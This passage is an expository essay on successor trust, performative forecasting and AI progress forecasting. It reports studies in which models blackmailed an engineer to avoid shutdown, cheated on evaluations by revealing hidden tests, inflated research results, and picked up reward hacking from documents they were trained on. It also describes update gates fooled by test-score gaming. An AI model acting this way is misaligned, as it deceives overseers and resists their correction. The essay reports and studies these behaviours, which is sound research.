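Pr<sub>now</sub>(φ, given that Pr<sub>later</sub>(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that eventually vanishes". Suppose the inductor currently gives φ a probability of 30 per cent. If we ask how likely φ would be on the assumption that, after a lot more thinking, it will put φ above 95 per cent, it answers at least about 95 per cent. It expects to change its mind only for good reasons. (The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, because of sentences like the one about its own price. If the later price would make a sentence false, the inductor doesn't defer to it.)

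The waterworks AI needed to prove that everything its successor proved was true. A logical inductor assumes only that what it will later find likely is in fact likely, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out. Its later self has also had much more computing time, so it resembles what Vinge called a weakly superhuman mind. The earlier self can't predict what the later one will conclude about φ, but it has good reason to defer to that conclusion.

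An inductor can learn to trust a theory stronger than the one it started with. If standard set theory is consistent, an inductor that learns from proofs in Peano arithmetic can come to expect no contradiction in set theory, which proves more than Peano arithmetic, within any length of proof that a program can specify. In the series T<sub>5</sub>, T<sub>4</sub>, T<sub>3</sub>, by contrast, each agent could trust only a weaker theory.

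However, a successor can reason consistently and still reach false conclusions. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, a successor could reason from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without ever reaching a contradiction.

### What a logical inductor can't guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It has to simulate a growing number of traders and then search by brute force for prices that none of them can beat.

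A deeper problem, which a faster algorithm wouldn't fix, is that the theorems describe what happens in the long run and set no limit on how long that is. If someone replaced all of a logical inductor's prices on the 23rd day with zeros, or gave it bad prices on a million days, it would still count as a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from a finite number of mistakes. So even if you know that a system satisfies the criterion, you can't conclude anything definite about the forecast it makes today. Someone deciding whether to switch on a successor needs a limit on the error in that forecast.

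The method also learns from long series of similar questions whose answers we eventually find out, but "Will the first superintelligence do what we want?" is a single question, and we might get the answer only once.

The theorems are about beliefs, and a logical inductor has no goals. Its prices would not stop a successor with excellent beliefs about chemistry from using them to poison the reservoir. In the waterworks example, parent and successor shared the goal G because we stipulated it in a formal language both could use. *Embedded Agency* points out that a designer may not fully understand its own goals. Such a designer would struggle to state a G for the successor to prove anything about.

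### Trust without proof

Since 2025, researchers have mostly looked for weaker kinds of trust. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose whichever action has the best expected result. Such an agent trusts its later self, in their sense, if it wouldn't choose to modify that self when given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

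Suppose that on Monday the waterworks AI could hard-wire its response to a burst pipe on Tuesday. In outline, the argument that it gains nothing by this is as follows:

1. Hard-wiring a response is worth exactly as much as making the same response freely. (The world rewards what the agent does and ignores how it thinks.)
2. So hard-wiring is worth no more than the best response available on Tuesday.
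3. The agent expects that a choice left until Tuesday will be worth at least as much as that best response.
4. Its way of choosing on Tuesday won't work against what it does on Monday.
5. So it has no reason to hard-wire anything.

The agent never works out what it will do on Tuesday, so this is the kind of trust Vinge's principle calls for. Most of the difficulty is in step 3, where the agent has to know how good its choice will be without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that it comes close to violating the principle.

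A working note that follows up their paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that a mistake in this step doesn't grow through the rest of the argument. If the agent misjudges the value of Tuesday's choice by at most two points, hard-wiring can look at most two points better than waiting. For the agent to tile, the error would still have to shrink to zero as the agent learned, and the note doesn't show that it will.

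The result is narrow in other ways too. Each modification can fix only one later response. The agent also judges its own future choices, whereas a designer would have to judge a new kind of mind. Demski and colleagues would like to build on logical induction, but their agents act on commitments they would have made at the start, when a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything. They also present their theorems as sketches.

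*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with a weaker requirement, that a system approximately trust its successor over a fixed period. In practice, systems that modify themselves often use an automated "gate", such as a set of tests, to accept or reject each proposed update. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof is another diagonal argument, using an update that behaves well if the gate rejects it and badly if the gate accepts it. Two weaker kinds of gate are also impossible: one that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time, and one that only has to find some improvement in any list of proposals that contains one.

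A gate that requires a checked proof of improvement can guarantee that it never accepts a bad update, though it may also reject some good ones, as some programming languages reject some sound programs. It is harder to say what such a proof would look like for a neural network.

Guarantees are also possible again if the gate runs a test of fixed length on a limited number of proposals and accepts only those that score higher, but they then apply to the test score rather than the true one. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. Something similar could happen at the waterworks if the gate tested each new version on a simulated week. A version that postponed slightly more maintenance than the last would deliver slightly more water that week, so the gate would approve it. After twenty such approvals, the test results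 would be the best so far, but the pipes would be close to bursting.

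## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can affect whether it comes true, because readers may act on it. The same difficulty arises when a logical inductor has to assign a probability to a sentence about that same probability.

A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes it false, and self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it true. For example, when a radio station predicts a jam on the ring road, drivers may take another route and keep the road clear. The sociologist Robert Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts about AI can work either way. A prediction that AI will soon be very profitable attracts investment that helps make it true, while a warning about a dangerous fault may prompt a company to fix it.

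The red-or-green machine falsifies every forecast it receives, but few people always do the opposite of what is forecast. Two papers from 1954 showed how much this difference helps the forecaster.

### A forecast that survives publication

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether an economist could publish a forecast and still be right after everyone had reacted to it. Herbert Simon asked the same about elections that year. Some voters switch to the party that is ahead in the polls, which Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues call the bandwagon effect in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, and others switch to the party that is behind, which they call the underdog effect. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a slightly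 different forecast would change the result only slightly.

For a single probability, the proof is short. Let *f*(*p*) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has published *p*. A self-consistent forecast is still correct after people have reacted to it, so we need a *p* for which *f*(*p*) = *p*. The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* can't be negative when *p* is 0 or positive when *p* is 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If *f* is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1. For several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of five parties, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It implies, for example, that if you spread out a map of a park on the ground in that park, some point on the map lies exactly on the spot it represents.

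Suppose a health service publishes the probability *p* that a city's hospitals will run out of beds this winter. The higher the figure, the more people get vaccinated, and the true probability becomes

*f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*.

If the service publishes 0, nobody takes precautions and the probability is 0.8. If it then publishes 0.8, so many people get vaccinated that the probability falls to 0.32. A self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people react to it, must satisfy *p* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5.

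The theorem shows that such a number exists, but the forecaster can find it only by knowing how people will react. Critics have also objected that votes come in whole numbers, so an electorate can't react continuously. This matters little in a large election. If adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast will be within one vote of the result.

Several forecasts may each be self-consistent, which is a more awkward problem. If an analyst says that Merton's bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the depositors stay calm and her forecast may be correct. If she says 95 per cent, she starts a run, and that forecast may be correct too. She cannot choose between the two figures on grounds of accuracy, and her choice largely determines what happens to the bank.

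In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a general model of markets under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### When no published number is right

In the simplest case where no self-consistent forecast exists, the reaction to the forecast changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a mayor reads the published probability of a flood. If the forecast is below 0.5, she does nothing, and the true probability is 0.9. If it is 0.5 or more, she has volunteers build a wall of sandbags, and the true probability is 0.1. Every forecast below 0.5 is too low and every other forecast is too high, so the forecaster can't publish a correct one.

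A forecaster could keep the forecast correct by keeping it secret. If the mayor does nothing when she hears nothing, a secret forecast of 0.9 will be right, but the town will probably flood. It is more useful to publish two conditional forecasts, 0.9 if the town does nothing and 0.1 if it builds the wall. Both stay correct after publication, and they give the mayor the information she needs. The forecaster still hasn't predicted which she will do, and the forecasts would fail if she responded in a way the forecaster hadn't considered.

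The forecaster could also toss a coin each time and publish either 0.49 or 0.51. Over many towns with mayors like this one, half would do nothing and half would build the wall, so about half would flood (the average of 0.9 and 0.1). The forecasts would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who rounded them to 0.5, but someone who read the second decimal place could do much better, because towns given 0.49 would flood with probability 0.9. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that one can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions affect them. That result is consistent with this example because the proof is about passing statistical tests, which is less demanding than getting each published number right.

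A crowd's response to a public forecast may be easier to predict than a mayor's. Suppose thousands of householders decide separately whether to put out sandbags, some acting at a forecast of 0.4 and others waiting for 0.6. If the true probability falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 as the published forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a forecast of 0.5 will match the true probability. The development of advanced AI depends on decisions by a few companies and governments, so forecasts of it may be more like the mayor's case.

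### Porridge or prunes

Donald MacKay, a Scottish scientist who studied the brain and information theory, thought that a single person's choices were unpredictable in this way even if physics determined all of them. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines that you are about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast. A "super-observer" can calculate your choice from the complete state of your brain. If he keeps quiet, he can be right. If he shows you his prediction, reading it changes your brain, and he faces the same endless updating as Popper's calculating machine.

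MacKay uses this to separate voluntary acts from involuntary ones. Once a sneeze has got far enough, you will sneeze whatever anybody tells you. But if someone tells you that you will have porridge, you can still change your mind. He concludes that you are free in the sense that matters, because you could prove wrong anyone who told you what you will choose.

The 1954 papers suggest that the super-observer can avoid the regress of endless corrections if he can find a prediction that comes true once you have heard it. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, gives his own hotel breakfasts as an example. If someone told him that he would have the full English without beans, he would believe it and be right, because he never has the beans. MacKay accepted that a person would be correct to believe a prediction adjusted in this way, but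 he held that they would not be mistaken to disbelieve it, since their disbelief would have made it false. The philosopher William Hasker replied with a prediction that also states that the person will believe it. He complained that nothing could ever count as inevitable on MacKay's terms.

The main reply to MacKay is that a statement can be true even if a particular person can't believe it. C. J. F. Williams, another of the critics Coghill discusses, used statements of the form "Anna is mistaken in thinking that it is Tuesday". Such a statement may well be true, but Anna can't believe it without contradicting herself, and nobody would conclude that the day of the week is still open for her. Similarly, if the super-observer's secret prediction is "porridge", then you will have porridge, even though you can't make use of that truth beforehand.

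Coghill adds that in MacKay's deterministic world only the link between brain state and choice is necessary, and that you can accept that link as readily as the super-observer can. He thinks a version of the argument built on possible worlds could still succeed.

### Retraining on the results

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem because companies retrain their models on data that earlier versions have influenced. If a bank's model predicts that a customer will default, the bank may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues call predictions performative if using them changes the data they are supposed to predict. Retraining replaces a model's settings with those that would have made the smallest errors on the data produced while the model was in use. A model is "performatively stable" if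 retraining leaves it unchanged, which makes it the equivalent of a self-consistent forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles down at a stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around the best settings, and β measures how much a change in the data shifts the slope of that curve. The paper also shows that no looser limit would work in general.

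The hospital forecast meets this condition if the health service measures its errors by squaring them, because γ/β is then 1 and ε is 0.6. Suppose the service first publishes 0.8, and each winter after that publishes the probability that resulted from its last forecast. Its forecasts will be 0.8, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, 0.54 and so on, each 40 per cent closer to 0.5 than the one before. Now suppose people react more strongly, so that *f*(*p*) = 1.25 − 1.5*p*, cut off at 0 and 1. The self-consistent forecast is still 0.5, but a service that starts at 0.6 will publish 0.35, 0.73 and 0.16, and then alternate between 1 and 0 for ever.

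A stable forecast doesn't always have the smallest error. Suppose an analyst's forecast *p* affects investors, so that a start-up survives with probability 0.2 + 0.7*p*. The stable forecast is 2/3, because announcing it makes the probability of survival 2/3. If we score the analyst by the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure), her average penalty at 2/3 is about 0.22. If she announces that the start-up is certain to survive, it survives nine times in ten and her average penalty is 0.1. She does better by exaggerating, because the exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable.

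*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* argues that even a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty can reward an AI "oracle", which only answers questions, for steering events through its answers. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider training that corrects the oracle's forecast against the outcome but gives it no credit for changing the outcome. In the start-up example, this training would move the forecast towards 2/3.

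Language models also affect their successors, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones generated. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a proof that retraining still converges if a small enough share of the new data is machine-generated. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that if the share is too large, a model may stop producing some kinds of text altogether, which is one form of model collapse.

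### Hyperstition

Nick Land and others call an idea that makes itself real a "hyperstition". In an interview in *Hyperstition* (Carstens, 2009), Land defines it as the "experimental (techno-)science of self-fulfilling prophecies". He says a hyperstition helps bring about what it describes, whereas a superstition is merely false. His examples include cyberspace, a fictional idea that attracted the investment that made it real, and Jerusalem, which became central to world history partly because believers treated it as central. His remarks on asset prices in "Teleoplexy" draw on the same idea.

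Land allows that hyperstition works only in "favorable" circumstances, which he says need further investigation. This is a large qualification, since more than a century of writing about time machines has not produced one. The term also doesn't cover self-defeating forecasts, which are at least as common in discussions of danger. But researchers can test the idea on language models, because they learn from text that includes predictions about how AI will behave.

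### Training AI on predictions about AI

Novels, films and safety research are full of AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on this material might behave like those systems when it acts as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing something other than what the developers intended. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

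An early test came from Anthropic in January 2025. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two large sets of documents about the company's model Claude. One set described Claude as prone to "reward hacking", or getting a high score in ways the user wouldn't want, and the other said it never did this. Neither set contained examples of it. The largest model's rate of reward hacking was 4.7 per cent before this training, 9.1 per cent after training on the first set, and 3.5 per cent after training on the second instead. Two smaller models each responded to only one of the sets. More realistic training afterwards removed the worst effects and weakened the others. The researchers had also used far more text on this subject than a model's training data would normally contain.

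Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The training data differed only in its material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented articles and stories about AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's. Each model then answered questions that offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action. One question came from a passage in the AI 2027 scenario about an AI designing its successor. Only some of the questions involved situations like those in the invented documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

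| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Very little | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9 | 6 |

The second row suggests that ordinary discussion of AI does make a model worse. But the extra bad examples had no effect on questions they didn't match, while the good examples helped with both matching and non-matching questions. After further training to be a safe and helpful assistant, and when instructed to behave well, the model with good examples still gave 9 per cent misaligned answers, against 34 per cent for the model that had read ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one at this stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train bad behaviour out of a model that has seen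 examples of it. Their models were small, they trained each only once, and the tests involved choosing between two written answers, which is very different from acting in the world.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the results followed the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In most conversational tests, the model trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a model trained on neither set. In tests where the models acted on their own, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that both sets may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model, in which case the documents' topic mattered more than whether they portrayed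 AI as good or bad.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic report a larger effect in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In a fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think the models treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned about AI characters, probably from science fiction. In a related test, a Claude model behaved worse when the AI in the story had another name. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. But the documents also explained why some conduct is better, so this wasn't purely a test of whether models behave as they are predicted to.

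Later training can easily outweigh what a model has read. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical examples if they had first read different descriptions of how they should behave. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust this effect is. A model read 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules even when it costs them money. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit required the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still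 endorsed the charter about as often as before.

These results suggest that gloomy forecasts alone are unlikely to make an AI system fulfil them. Developers can also read such forecasts and respond to them. *Teaching Claude why*, published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials in one test, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test. Anyone who predicted from the early figures that later models would blackmail would have been wrong, partly because those figures led Anthropic to change its training. Anthropic says its checks still can't rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in some other situation.

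Publishing the test also makes it harder to repeat. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training ended before Anthropic publicly described the blackmail scenario, so that training couldn't have included it. A newer model may have been trained on both the scenario and the commentary on it, and may recognise the test.

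## Forecasting AI progress when AI does the research

AI systems now do some of the research that determines how fast AI improves, so they can affect whether a forecast about AI comes true without ever reading it. The statistician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so in the passage Thorstad quotes, Good infers that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

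Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If the first redesign makes the machine 10 per cent better, and each later one brings half the percentage gain of the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21 per cent better than the original. Good needed a further premise about how large the improvements are and how long each one takes, and a forecaster has to estimate both.

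### A growth model with feedback

Let *A* be the capability of the best AI, on a scale where its level at the start is 1. A simple model of the feedback is

*dA*/*dt* = *g* · *A*<sup>1+*b*</sup>.

Capability then grows at a proportional rate of *g* · *A*<sup>*b*</sup> per year. If *b* is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *b* is positive, better AI speeds up further improvement. For example, a tenfold rise in capability increases the growth rate by 26 per cent if *b* = 0.1, and more than triples it if *b* = 0.5.

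For positive *b* the solution is

*A*(*t*) = (1 − *bgt*)<sup>−1/*b*</sup>,

which goes to infinity when *t* reaches 1/(*bg*). If *g* is 0.5 a year, this happens after 20 years for *b* = 0.1 and after 4 years for *b* = 0.5.

| Years from start | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.48 | 5.08 | 16 |
| 4 | 7.39 | 9.31 | infinite |
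| 10 | 148 | 1,024 | |
| 19 | 13,360 | 10 trillion | |

After a year, the first two columns differ by just over 1 per cent. If our measurements could be wrong by a factor of two, we would need more than six years of data to tell exponential growth from a curve that goes to infinity in year 20.

Older data don't help much, because people did nearly all the research then. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and an AI that does the work of one more. If the AI becomes twice as productive, total effort rises from 101 to 102, which is too small a change to detect amid the normal variation in research progress. Once the AI does the work of 100 people, the same doubling raises total effort from 200 to 300. The early data would look the same whether the later feedback from better AI to faster research was weak or strong.

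It is also unclear what *A* measures. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, whether growth is exponential depends partly on the index chosen. If one index of capability grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and we have no obvious reason to prefer either.

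### What would stop the explosion

No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must fail before its final date. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues that fitted the history of world population very well and implied that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date passed three weeks ago, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

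The need for chips, energy and experiments would slow AI progress even if AI did the research. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and researchers spend five of them thinking and writing code and the other five waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would make the project twice as fast. Making that AI a thousand times smarter would not shorten the project further unless it also found a way to run fewer or shorter experiments. Expanding the supply of chips and energy would also be slow, because new chip factories and power stations take years to build.

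Thorstad's main objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. He concludes that predictions of sustained, accelerating growth need very strong evidence. As an example of such a prediction, he gives Nick Bostrom's model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

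Chips nevertheless improved faster than research productivity fell. They doubled about 21 times in those years, while productivity fell eighteenfold, which is a little over four halvings, so there were about five doublings for each halving. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, and each doubling had doubled the research they did, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Whether *b* is positive for AI therefore depends on how much more useful research a better AI does. Thorstad is right that nobody has established that *b* is positive, but his historical examples don't establish that it is zero or negative either.

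In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the effort rises with intelligence and the resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall (2015) objects in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that growth becomes linear if the resistance rises in step with the effort.

He then asks how a system could get better at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence, just by rewriting itself. It could make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting assumptions intelligently without evidence, since by definition they are what it believed before it saw any. That leaves new data, which it has to collect from the world. So a program with access only to its own code would soon stop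 improving.

But AI companies buy more chips every year, and in some subjects new data are easy to produce. A model can attempt a million programming problems, have another program check its answers, and learn from the results. Benthall's argument is much stronger for subjects such as medicine or politics, where someone has to wait and see what happens.

### Scaling laws and GPT-4

Forecasters have done best at predicting a language model's "loss". The model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does on average. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, more data and larger models. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can always guess the next word. If every tenfold increase in computing power removes 10 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss, for example,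 a ten-thousandfold increase leaves 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66 per cent, of the original avoidable loss.

OpenAI used a curve of this kind to predict GPT-4's loss shortly after training began. It fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. In its March 2023 technical report, the company said the prediction had been very accurate. It had also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems.

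These forecasts had advantages that a forecast of AI in 2030 doesn't have. OpenAI knew how much computing power it would use, the training method stayed the same, and the model did none of the research. The loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. GPT-4 did much better than earlier models on one reasoning test where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so extending that trend would have given the wrong forecast.

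### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to usefulness. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) calls the 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon measures difficulty by how long people take, and the AI itself usually works several times faster. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

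In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR also tried a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, like the ones with positive *b*, and found that an exponential fitted much better. This is weak evidence about the future, since AI was doing hardly any AI research for most of those years.

Growth has remained roughly exponential since then, but it has become faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), it was about 3.6 months by November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person a working week. Astra came out about fourteen months after GPT-5. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon would have given Astra a horizon of about 9 hours if it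 doubled every seven months, or about 26 hours if it doubled every four.

Forecasters who departed from the trend did not do reliably better. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was just over two hours. Ajeya Cotra of METR underestimated progress. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. Less than two months later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecasts much too conservative.

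The measurements are also getting worse as the models get better, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested in the same setup, for instance by finding ways to reveal hidden tests. R&D World reports that discarding the attempts in which it cheated gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said it didn't consider any of its figures for Sol robust. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart using much longer tasks.

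METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

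### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes the next few years almost month by month. In the scenario, AI assistants make a fictional company's research on algorithms 50 per cent faster in early 2026. Better assistants then speed up the research further, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

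The scenario extends METR's trend by assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes four months and each one after it takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, all the doublings, however many there are, fit into 40 months. This is the same growth model as before, with *b* at about 0.15.

AI progress soon fell behind the scenario's forecasts. In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread begun by tdo (2025), readers compared the scenario with GPT-5's results. In the scenario, AI scored 85 per cent on a well-known programming test by the end of August 2025, but the best actual score was about 75 per cent. The scenario also forecast that AI would succeed on four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of that year. In August, GPT-5 reached that success rate only on tasks of up to 25 minutes.

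The authors have revised and graded their own work more openly than most forecasters. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than before, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Two months later they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while many of the descriptive predictions had come true on time. After the strong results of early 2026, they moved their dates earlier. The scenario's most dramatic events are still in the future, so nobody can grade those predictions yet.

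Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that both the *AI 2027* scenario and METR's trend are far too optimistic about ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published data on the length of task their own staff can give an AI with an 80% chance of success. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. For *AI 2027*, he gets ratios of more than 110. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a definite test of success, and most office work has neither. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff hand over may be impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to equate a "working week" on METR's chart with a week of somebody's job.

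The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio would have rejected any scenario with dates. In *Superintelligence*, he responded to a January 2022 newspaper article that predicted AI would surpass the human brain by 2029. He wrote that there was "no scientific basis" for such predictions, because research can stall for decades or leap forward after one breakthrough. He thought we should be warier of more precise predictions. He was still confident that people could build AI smarter than themselves, since brains are machines and computers can have more memory and fewer biases. He was much less sure that they could build AI that is *vastly* smarter.

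Bengio's warning about breakthroughs is a version of the new-knowledge argument. It applies to *AI 2027*, but less to METR's trend, which has continued through several changes in how developers train their models. After the release of ChatGPT, Bengio became willing to give dates, and in 2023 he estimated that AI would probably surpass people within 5 to 20 years. That range is wide enough to be consistent with most of his earlier objections.

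### Tests of automated AI research

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked AI researchers which parts of their work AI would take over. They expected AI to do the engineering before it could come up with good ideas, and this forecast has been largely accurate.

Two years later Owen tested the ideas directly for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In the experiment, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new method of improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours on an AI chip and no internet access. Owen compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after adjusting for how much slower it was to run. Fable 5's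 method brought no improvement.

Both models then exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote privately that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye (2026), summarising the report, point out that people would have to check everything such a researcher produced, which takes away much of the benefit. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised the human paper, did better but still didn't match it. So the models had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

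Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the research questions from two unpublished papers. For each paper, the agent had six days and $3,000 of Claude Opus 4.8 usage. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

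The agent's first ideas were close to those of the human authors. It tested them on tiny or artificial datasets, decided they didn't work, and abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours. It asked other AI systems for dozens of reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. It finished with more than half of its model-usage budget unused. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

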